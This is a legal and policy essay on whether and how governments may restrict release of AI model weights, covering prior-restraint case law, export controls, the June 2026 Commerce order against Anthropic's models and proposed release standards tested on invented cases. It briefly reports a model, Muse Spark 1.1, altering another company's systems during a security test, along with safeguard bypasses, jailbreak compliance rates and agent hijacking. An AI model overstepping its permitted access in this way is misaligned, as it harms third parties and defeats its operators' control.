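EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group of volunteers, and in 2022 it published GPT-NeoX-20B, then one of the largest language models that anyone could download. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing power. A volunteer group that trains a capable model will nearly always need such a sponsor, and the sponsor can insist on tests that the volunteers could not afford themselves.

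Someone who re-uploads a model's weights usually adds very little, because the file is already public. One exception is the person who made the weights of Meta's LLaMA model public in 2023 by posting them on an internet forum, when Meta was giving them only to approved researchers. Another is anyone who removes a model's safeguards before sharing it, because that changes what other people receive. The law should treat these two kinds of people as publishers and the ordinary re-uploader as something closer to a bookseller.

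California and the states that copied it base their heavier duties on a company's revenue. California's SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid these duties by releasing a model through a small subsidiary. But a start-up that has raised billions from investors can avoid them if it has hardly any customers.

If weights are speech, duties based on size also carry some legal risk. Minnesota taxed newspapers' paper and ink but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only eleven publishers paid the tax in 1974. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), partly because it seemed to penalise a few of the largest newspapers. A testing duty based on size is easier to defend, because a company's size affects whether it can afford the tests, whereas Minnesota only wanted money, which it could have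 raised from a broader tax.

The rules on whether a model may be released should be the same for publishers of every size. A small laboratory that publishes a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen creates the same danger as Google would, and an exemption for small publishers would soon attract people who wanted to avoid the rule. A publisher's size should still determine whether it pays for the tests, whether it carries insurance and how much paperwork it files.

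### Whose intent counts as the company's

A law that punishes only deliberate or reckless releases needs a way to decide what a company intended. American federal law has a broad rule under which a company is criminally liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for illegal rebates that one of its managers had arranged.

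If an engineer secretly posts his employer's weights to help a gang of hackers, the law does not attribute his criminal purpose to the company, because he is not trying to benefit it. But if a sales manager promotes a model to the same gang to win its business, the company may be guilty even if the directors knew nothing about it. Some states follow the narrower Model Penal Code, under which a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it.

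In a large laboratory, the knowledge that would make a release reckless may be split among several people. One team might find that the model gives good advice about pathogens and another that its safeguards are easy to remove, while the executive who approves the release has read neither report. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew. Other courts have resisted this approach. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a jury combine the knowledge of innocent employees to prove that a company had knowingly made false claims.

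Adding up what different employees knew is a reasonable way to decide whether a company was negligent, since a careful company would have passed the reports on. It is a poor way to prove recklessness, because no single person was aware of the whole risk. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring a named executive to read the test results and sign the decision to publish. Congress imposed a similar requirement in 2002, when it made chief executives certify their companies' financial reports. If the executive signed after reading that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, prosecutors would not have to piece together what different employees knew. An executive who had not read the results could not truthfully sign.

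## Restrictions imposed before release and the procedures they require

Prosecutors can use an executive's approval of a dangerous release as evidence, but a conviction does not recover the released weights. The threat of prison will deter some developers, but not those who believe their model is safe or those in countries that refuse to extradite. A government that wants to keep a particular model out of circulation therefore has to prevent its release.

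American law strongly favors punishing harmful speech after publication over restricting it beforehand. A newspaper accused of libel can defend itself at a public trial and pay damages if it loses. A censor decides in private, and risks more blame for approving something harmful than for refusing something harmless. Officials reviewing models would have the same bias. If an agency approved a model that somebody then used in an attack, Congress would hold hearings, but hardly anyone would notice the research that a refusal had prevented.

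### Court orders against publication

In 1927 Jay Near helped start the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused the police chief of protecting gangsters and blamed Jews for the city's crime. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper unless its publisher proved that the articles were true and his motives good. A judge barred Near from publishing such a paper again. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the order 5–4. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication, and that officials who thought the paper had lied about them could sue for libel.

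Hughes allowed exceptions. In wartime, for instance, a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. Some model releases are similar in that a single disclosure can enable harm that no later correction would prevent. But a sailing date stops mattering when the ship arrives, so the government has to restrain the newspaper only briefly, while a model can stay dangerous for years.

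In 1971 the Nixon administration went to court to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers six to three. The short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Lawyers now quote the standard from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute this phrase to the whole Court, but only Stewart and White signed the opinion. The newspapers would not have had a majority without their votes.

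A government trying to block a release of weights could show fairly easily that the damage would be irreparable. It would struggle to show that the damage was direct, because a criminal has to choose to use the model, or immediate, because an attack may take months to prepare. The hardest thing to show would be that the damage would "surely" occur. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on an undefended network in one of ten attempts, which is far from proof that real-world harm is certain.

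The government did meet Stewart's standard once, before the trial judge in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The freelance writer Howard Morland had worked out from unclassified sources and interviews how a hydrogen bomb works, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document, and the government can ask a court to prevent its disclosure. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March 1979. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it could help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. His reasoning, which has the same weakness as *Dennis*, was that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but a wrong ruling against the government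 might help to cause a nuclear war.

While the case continued, a researcher found government reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Warren kept the injunction in place because officials had declassified the reports by mistake. On 16 September, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, about the bomb's design. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

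An injunction against one AI developer would be just as fragile, since a single employee could make it useless by leaking the weights.

### Bans on particular content and licensing schemes

In Mark and Scher's terms, the injunction against *The Progressive* was a classic prior restraint, and licensing is an administrative one. Under a licensing scheme, a developer submits a model and an agency approves it if it passes the required tests, but no kind of model is forbidden outright. Their examples are the American agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. They think a moratorium on model development would be closer to a classic restraint.

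The distinction is useful but less firm than it sounds. Press freedom began largely as opposition to licensing, which English printers were subject to until 1695. Mark and Scher also quote a Supreme Court definition of prior restraint that includes both "administrative and judicial orders", and a developer who is refused a licence cannot publish, just as Near could not. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) offers the analysis as a starting point for future work, which seems a fair description of this part.

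Still, a judge considering an injunction asks whether one publication is dangerous enough to stop, while a judge considering a licensing law also asks whether its procedure would catch the agency's mistakes. The judge can strike down the law even if the agency has never made a mistake.

A publisher who defies an injunction usually cannot argue at trial that it was unconstitutional, because he should have appealed against it, but somebody who ignores a licensing law can challenge the law's constitutionality at trial. This is a valuable protection for most publishers, but a developer of a dangerous model could exploit it by releasing the weights first and challenging the law afterwards. Even if the developer lost, the weights would already be public. A licensing law for weights would therefore need to let the agency get an injunction within hours of learning that somebody was about to release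 a model without a licence.

### The safeguards in Freedman v. Maryland

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him for not submitting it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The justices allowed film licensing but objected that an exhibitor who disagreed with the censors had to start a lawsuit himself, that the courts had no deadline for deciding it, and that he could not show the film in the meantime. Justice William Brennan's opinion set out the procedures a state must follow instead.

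Under *Freedman*, a censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof. An exhibitor often has too little at stake in one film to pay for a lawsuit, so if exhibitors had to sue, the censor's decision would usually be final. An agency reviewing weights would likewise have to persuade a judge that publishing them would materially raise an attacker's chance of success. The developer would have most of the evidence, but the agency could demand it without shifting the burden of proof. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago rule requiring exhibitors to submit films for inspection, and *Freedman* left that ruling in place. A similar rule could require a developer to hand over the model and its test results. If the developer held something back, the judge could assume that it would hurt the developer's case.

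Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must also either license the film or ask a court to stop it. The British and American institutes published their preliminary findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot announced the model, so 30 days should be enough for that kind of test. For biology, the agency would have to rely on quick tests, because a laboratory trial like Hong's takes months.

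If the agency misses its deadline, the developer should be free to publish. Otherwise, the agency could block any model by doing nothing. Under this default, a staff shortage could lead to an irreversible release, but an agency with real grounds for concern can usually file a case within the month.

Finally, a judge has to rule quickly. Until then, the state may only preserve the status quo, and only for "the shortest fixed period compatible with sound judicial resolution". Before a release, the status quo is that the public does not have the weights, so *Freedman* already permits the short hold a regulator would need. Brennan pointed to a New York procedure that gave a judge two days after the hearing to decide whether a book was obscene. Nobody could assess an AI model that fast. A better guide is a 1971 case about obscene photographs, in which the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14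 days to go to court and the trial judge 60 days to decide. Sixty days would be tight for a case about weights, but possible if the judge appointed an independent expert and heard the most dangerous evidence in private.

Mark and Scher add a requirement of clear standards, which comes mainly from other cases. Birmingham, Alabama, could refuse a march permit on grounds as vague as "decency" or "convenience", and it prosecuted the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth for marching without one. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969. A law that let an agency block any model posing "an unacceptable risk to national security" would have the same fault. The agency should have to name the harm, the test it used, and the public models it compared with the new one.

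### Content-neutral permits

An agency might try to avoid some of these duties by arguing that it has no interest in the content of a model's output. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people, and it refused some applications from campaigners for legalising marijuana. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the city did not have to follow *Freedman*, because its rules concerned crowds and damage to the parks and applied whatever the speakers' message. The city could therefore refuse a permit without going to court to defend its decision.

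Mark and Scher go too far in concluding from *Thomas* that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards. Justice Antonin Scalia still required standards precise enough for a court to review. He approved Chicago's rules because they listed the grounds for refusal and required the city to decide within 28 days and explain each refusal.

Whether a review of weights counts as content-neutral may depend on the danger being tested for. Testers can watch a model break into a network, but they have to read its advice on making a pathogen, and Mark and Scher accept that a court may treat text-based tests as regulation of content. An agency would then owe developers more procedure when testing for biological risks than when testing for hacking, although a mistaken release is probably worse in biology. A legislature would do better to apply the *Freedman* procedure to both.

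Courts have also relaxed *Freedman* for business licences. In a 1990 case about Dallas's licensing of sex shops, three justices wrote that the city did not have to go to court itself to defend a refusal, because an owner who cannot open without a licence has a strong incentive to sue. A large laboratory has a similar incentive, but a university group that wants to give away one model may, like the film exhibitors considered in *Freedman*, have too little at stake to sue.

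### Safeguards whether or not weights are speech

Since no court has settled whether weights are speech, legislators do not know which of these procedures the Constitution requires. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections without waiting for an answer. Mark and Scher give similar advice, reasoning that lawmakers who assume strong protection are less likely to lose a lawsuit once the system is running.

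A better reason to agree with Vagle is that the safeguards protect against mistakes officials can make about any product. An official can refuse a harmless model out of caution, ignore an application for months, or favour a company with friends in government, regardless of how a court classifies model weights.

An opponent could reply that judges designed these safeguards for films, where a mistaken licence meant at worst that some people saw something obscene. If a judge wrongly clears a model that helps make pathogens, no appeal can undo the mistake. This is a good argument for keeping the hold in place during one fast appeal, but a weaker one for letting the agency decide alone. An agency can also approve a dangerous model by mistake, and without a court nobody would catch its mistaken refusals.

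The work the procedure requires is a more practical concern. Nine Chinese companies alone have produced hundreds of models, and no agency could prepare court cases about more than a handful. If the law covered only models that came close to being able to cause one of a short list of grave harms, the agency would not need to prepare more, and most developers would never have to apply for a licence.

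### Export controls and published files

The United States has no general licensing scheme for publishing model weights. The nearest equivalent is export control, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. A company needs the bureau's permission to send certain technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the country.

These regulations exempt software and technology that are already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exemption to the Berman Amendment and traces both to First Amendment values. Posting a file on an open website normally counts as making it public, so a developer that publishes weights this way usually needs no licence. The bureau can narrow the exemption, as it did in 2020 when it extended its controls to files posted online that a 3D printer can turn directly into gun parts.

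The Biden administration chose not to narrow the exemption for AI. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the bureau's reason for exempting open-weight models, that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner, but not to publish them for anyone to download. This difference makes more sense given that the strongest open-weight models were weaker than the strongest closed ones.

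The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. Harvard Law Review calls this a rescission, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the rule has had no practical effect on weights.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed mandatory licensing at the time. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closed models it had launched that week. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had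 90 minutes to comply.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had often used these letters to stop sales of chips to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic.

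Commerce cited two provisions.

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

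Neither was a secure basis for the order. Commerce used a provision about a few countries to cut off Canadians' access. It also treated use of a hosted model as an export, although customers receive the model's answers and not its weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that companies had relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote use, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

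Rozenshtein still found the legal theory plausible, partly because the regulations cover information necessary to develop controlled items, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. He thinks the weights themselves fit the law best. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for public software. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had never published the weights.

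The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that the government presented its evidence orally and settled the dispute through private letters.

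On 26 June, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said it would release its new model to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the 12 June controls on both Anthropic models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, but he did not say in that statement what had changed. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, and Mythos 5 came back for about 100 vetted American institutions.

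One customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who could no longer use the models. On 23 June it filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in a federal court in Washington, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and that the models were informational materials. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes its complaint that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case, so the court did not rule on whether Commerce had acted lawfully.

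### The letter against the Freedman safeguards

*Freedman* did not clearly bind Commerce, because the department had restricted a hosted service rather than a publication. The case is still a reasonable standard for judging whether the department treated Anthropic fairly.

| Safeguard | What Commerce did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Published none before or after the order | No |
| Burden on the government | Told Anthropic to apply for a licence, and gave its own evidence orally | No |
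| Short, fixed period | Imposed the order at once with no published end date, and lifted it after 18 days | Short, but not fixed |
| Government goes to court | Did not go to court, so a customer sued | No |
| Quick ruling by a judge | Ended the order before any ruling | No |

The strongest point in Commerce's favour is that the order lasted 18 days, less time than Chicago may take to decide on a park permit. But Commerce alone decided when to end it. Suing was also hard, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review of agency action. A challenger has to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion had criticised the encryption rules of the 1990s for similar reasons, since they allowed open-ended delays without proper court review.

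Commerce's best defence is that it faced an emergency. If people could use Fable 5 to produce working attacks, a month of procedure would have been too slow. But *Freedman* does not require officials to wait while a court decides. Commerce could have imposed the order that Friday and brought written evidence to a judge the following week. It also had less reason to hurry than it would have had with open weights, since Anthropic could ban users or switch off the model at any time. An immediate hold makes much more sense just before an open release, but the export regulations give Commerce the least power over open releases.

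Most proposals for reform would add safeguards that the letter lacked. Maldonado recommends written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, deadlines and a right of appeal. She would also require the government, before restricting a closed model, to show that its capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. Any evaluation of an open-weight model would take place before its weights are published. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress write them into law. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits, judicial review and the burden of proof on the government.

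Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case supports the idea that Congress should create the power. He voted for the newspapers because Congress had declined to let the president stop such publications, and he did not think courts should supply a power that Congress had refused.

### The August 2026 testing framework

The executive order of 2 June required a framework for voluntary testing by 1 August. The administration has disclosed little about the resulting programme. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

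Excluding open-weight models from voluntary testing before release is a mistake, because testing matters more for models that a later order cannot shut down. The First Amendment does not require this exclusion, since a company that freely agrees to a test has not been restrained.

It is hard to make sure that a developer agrees freely. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this advice as censorship. When OpenAI limited its new model at the government's request, Anthropic's models had been under restriction for two weeks, and a company in OpenAI's position might well have been afraid to refuse. A voluntary programme for open weights would be safer legally if the agency that tested a model had no power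 to punish a developer for declining.

Voluntary restraint can work without government pressure. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers in 1940, including one with a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But the physicists feared a common enemy, whereas AI companies are competing for customers.

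### China's proposed export ban

China may make restrictions compulsory. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Posting such a model on an international site would make it available abroad, so the proposal could stop Chinese developers from releasing these models openly unless the final rule exempts published files, as the American regulations do.

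The proposal is clearer than the June letter about which harms matter, because it names a capability and the targets it could be used to attack. It is less promising on procedure. Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, a company that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final. If the ministry applied the ban through that law, no court would check its judgement about a particular model.

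Even so, the Chinese rule could affect the supply of dangerous weights more than any American licensing law, because an American law could not make Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba wait before publishing in China.

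## Proposed release standards applied to four cases

Even under a fair procedure, an official needs a rule for deciding which releases to stop. Five published proposals contain one, and a regulator could build a sixth from the parts of speech law that suit model weights.

### No restriction on release

The simplest rule lets anyone publish any weights. The state punishes people who use a model to do harm, and strengthens defences elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for this approach, in which social media platforms moderate content, security companies close vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertiliser and synthetic biology services control the ingredients of weapons. Venzke (2024), in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, also contrasts restrictions on weights with rules against particular harmful uses. He points to the security benefits of open-source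 software, and to civil rights groups that want open models so they can test AI for discrimination in hiring and housing.

The record of open-source software is good evidence for most models, but weak evidence for a capability that nobody can defend against after release, because the rule assumes that some later defence works. Under the rule, there is also nobody to punish when a model acts on its own. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's internal systems during a security test, and that Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version.

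American federal policy is close to this rule, since the voluntary review of new models excludes those with open weights. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House has no plans to publish the review's framework. Tech Brew suggests that one reason for the exclusion is that a safety review achieves little if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. That is true of a review of safeguards, but testers can also measure what a model does without them.

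### Risks weighed against benefits

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were early to argue the opposite, that developers should not publish a highly capable model if the risks outweigh the benefits. They thought some future models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They were mainly concerned with extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They recommended that developers consider what people could do with a model after training it further, and whether there is a safer way to provide the benefits of openness. They also recommended that governments enforce this through licensing, liability or fines when the stakes are high enough.

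Their main reason was that attackers would probably gain more than defenders. Makers of ordinary software can usually fix a flaw once someone finds it. Flaws in a model take longer to study and are often hard to fix, and users don't have to install the fixes. This was a forecast, and Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. The rule also provides no common measure for risks and benefits, so two careful officials could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

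### Tiers according to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* would require developers to have credible evidence that a model's risks can be mitigated before opening it. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, through an application process like those for medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a controlled sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these levels of access.

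Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds. Developers could meet them with a safety case, which sets out specific claims about a model's safety with the evidence and reasoning for each. The main evidence for a common standard is how differently companies behave. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published weights that scored higher on general benchmarks. As the report notes, those benchmarks did not measure the same risks as Anthropic's tests. The contrast supports a shared threshold but does not help decide where to set it.

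### The November 2026 framework

In the framework by Tse and colleagues, a model belongs in the green zone, which allows full release, only if the risk from versions modified by others is also acceptable. Developers have to consider four kinds of user, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like their own. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

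How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs an outside audit and the most intensive evaluation, while one well behind them needs only light checks. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement of a model's risk rather than a series of separate tests. This approach is flexible but makes the result hard for developers to predict. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a company can follow such a process, but it does not show that staging the release prevented any attacks.

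### A safe harbour in return for scheduled releases

Antitrust law limits agreements between competing companies. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a protection from liability that would let them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. Unlike the other proposals, which concern when a developer may publish, this one would require some developers to publish.

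The argument is partly about commerce and partly about security. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. In 2025 the American government's testers at CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. This difference matters less for determined criminals, who can remove the safeguards from either kind, than for businesses, because CAISI also found that outsiders could hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models far more often than those built on American ones. The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models will be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish and pose no threat to their developers' trade secrets.

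### A standard assembled from speech law

A standard based on speech law would let a government stop a release only if it proved four things.

- **Listed severe harm.** People could use the model to cause a harm on a short list in the statute, such as an epidemic or a long failure of power or water supplies.
- **Proof of added risk.** It is more likely than not that publishing the weights would materially raise a particular kind of attacker's chance of success over the best public alternative.
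- **Last chance to prevent.** No defence that already exists would prevent the harm after the release.
- **No gentler measure.** Nothing short of stopping the release would protect people as well.

The developer's intent does not matter, and the agency would have to follow the *Freedman* procedure. No regulator has tried this combination. Courts have often decided whether a restriction is necessary, but they have rarely had to decide whether blocking a release is the last chance to prevent a distant harm.

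### Gentler measures

Whether a ban is necessary depends on how well milder measures work, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Delay** helps only if defenders can use the model in the meantime, and only until a rival publishes an equal one. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Withholding the weights of a model as good as the best closed one might therefore keep equal weights from the public for about four months. The gap also gives defenders some warning. NTIA noted in 2024 that closed models' abilities were a good indicator of what open-weight models would later be able to do, and recommended audits of some closed models partly for that reason.

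**Staged access** means a developer first offers the model to a small group or as a hosted service, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues explain that this lets the developer notice unexpected uses and improve its safeguards. But a criminal who knows the weights are coming has a good reason to wait, and nobody appears to have measured how much misuse staging prevents. A more technical version keeps part of the model on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part of a small model, but researchers do not yet know how hard this would be for a large one.

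**Access for vetted users** lets research continue without a public release. Institutions that run medical databases already check applicants and hold them to security rules. But one user can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A sandbox avoids this because users never hold the weights, but it doesn't work for a hospital that needs to run the model on its own computers. Both arrangements cost the developer money to run.

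**Filtered training data** has the best experimental support. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that several research groups greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtered models resist malicious retraining far better than models given safeguards after training. In independent tests, even the best of these added safeguards failed after only several hundred steps of retraining.

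Filtering has limits too. One version failed when researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and a filtered model can still answer questions about biological threats if the user gives it a textbook. Nobody knows whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computers without removing the ability to defend them. If a regulator discovers a danger after training and orders filtering, the developer has to train a new model.

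### Four invented releases

All the facts about these four models are invented.

- **The biology model.** An American laboratory has a language model that helps with a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. In a trial that used a harmless substitute, 40 of 100 trained biologists completed the step within eight weeks with the model's help. With the best public open-weight model, 20 of 100 did. Companies that screen DNA orders would not recognise the sequences involved.
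- **The duplicate.** Another American laboratory has a model that scores the same as three public ones, even after testers retrained it to be as harmful as possible. All four can break into small, poorly defended company networks.
- **The image model.** A company published an image model a year ago, and users adapted it thousands of times to make sexual pictures of real people. The company now wants to publish a second version, which can learn a face from 5 photographs instead of 20.
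- **The cyber model.** A company abroad announces a model and promises to publish the weights in 30 days. In tests, the model broke into 20 of 50 simulated water company networks with working alarms, compared with 4 of 50 for the best public open-weight model. It is also very good at finding and repairing flaws. Defenders would need 90 days to make the repairs, and attackers would need 20 days to adapt the weights.

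| Standard | Biology model | Duplicate | Image model | Foreign cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction on release | Release | Release | Release, and prosecute users | Release |
| Risks against benefits (Seger and colleagues) | Withhold for now | Release | Probably release | Probably withhold at first |
| Tiers (*Beyond the Binary*) | Vetted researchers only | Withhold unless shown to be safe | Outside its scope | Vetted users only, until shown to be safe |
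| November 2026 framework (Tse and colleagues) | Restricted access or suspension | Release after standard tests | Outside its scope | Staged release |
| Safe harbour (Manhattan Institute) | No duty to release unless it passes evaluation | Release on schedule if it passes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Speech-derived standard | Withhold, with regular reviews | Release | No ban | 40 more days, then release |

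### The duplicate and the choice of baseline

The standards disagree about the duplicate because only some of them compare a model with what is already public. The speech-derived standard does, so the government cannot prove any added risk. Tse and colleagues also regard the added risk as minimal when a model only repeats what people can already get cheaply. *Beyond the Binary* requires evidence that the model is safe, and a model that can break into company networks may not qualify, even if many others can do the same. The same writers similarly criticised OpenAI in Transformer for judging gpt-oss against a "moving target".

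They are right that the target changes, but withholding this model would protect nobody while criminals can download three like it. The model may or may not qualify for the safe harbour, depending on whether the independent evaluators compare it with its rivals.

### The image model and the list of harms

None of the six standards clearly blocks the image model's release, although the evidence of misuse is much stronger than in the other cases because it comes from real use. This is because *Beyond the Binary* and the November 2026 framework apply to advanced general-purpose models, Seger and colleagues were mostly worried about extreme risks, and sexual deepfakes are not on the speech-derived list of disasters. If a regulator did apply the tiers to the second version, the company would probably fail, since it could hardly claim that its safeguards had worked the first time.

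The aggregate-harm test, which adds up small injuries to many victims, could fill this gap. If the government met it, the company would have to train the second version without sexual images or pictures of children. That condition has to be in place before training starts, so the regulator should begin collecting cases soon after the first version appears.

### The biology model and the burden of proof

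Most of the standards restrict release of the biology model. The rule against restricting releases allows it because the rule relies on sellers of synthetic DNA to catch the attacker, which they would not do in this case. The speech-derived standard would also allow the release if the sellers' screening were good enough. The safe harbour only removes the laboratory's duty to publish, and a laboratory that never claimed the antitrust protection would have made no commitment to publish.

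The developer could argue that the trial exaggerates the danger because a patient attacker can keep trying. Suppose he has 48 weeks, or six periods of eight weeks, and that each period is independent of the others. His chance of completing the step is then

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74% with the older model, and 1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95% with the new one.

The new model doubles his chance in the first eight weeks but multiplies it by only about 1.3 over 48 weeks. That is still a material increase, and the government would probably win. Winning would be harder if the step were easy to retry and the older model already gave him a 95% chance.

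Suppose the trial had been smaller, and 8 of 20 biologists succeeded with the new model and 4 of 20 with the old one. These success rates match those in the larger trial, but with so few participants, chance alone could easily produce the difference. Under the speech-derived standard, the government would probably fail to prove the added risk, and the laboratory could publish. *Beyond the Binary* would require the laboratory to show that the risk was under control, so the weak trial would count against the laboratory. For a danger this grave, a short delay to run a larger trial seems better than either result.

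Even if the government won, the speech-derived standard would limit what it could forbid. Vetted researchers could still use the model, and the laboratory could still train and publish a version without the dangerous biological knowledge.

### The cyber model and the length of a restriction

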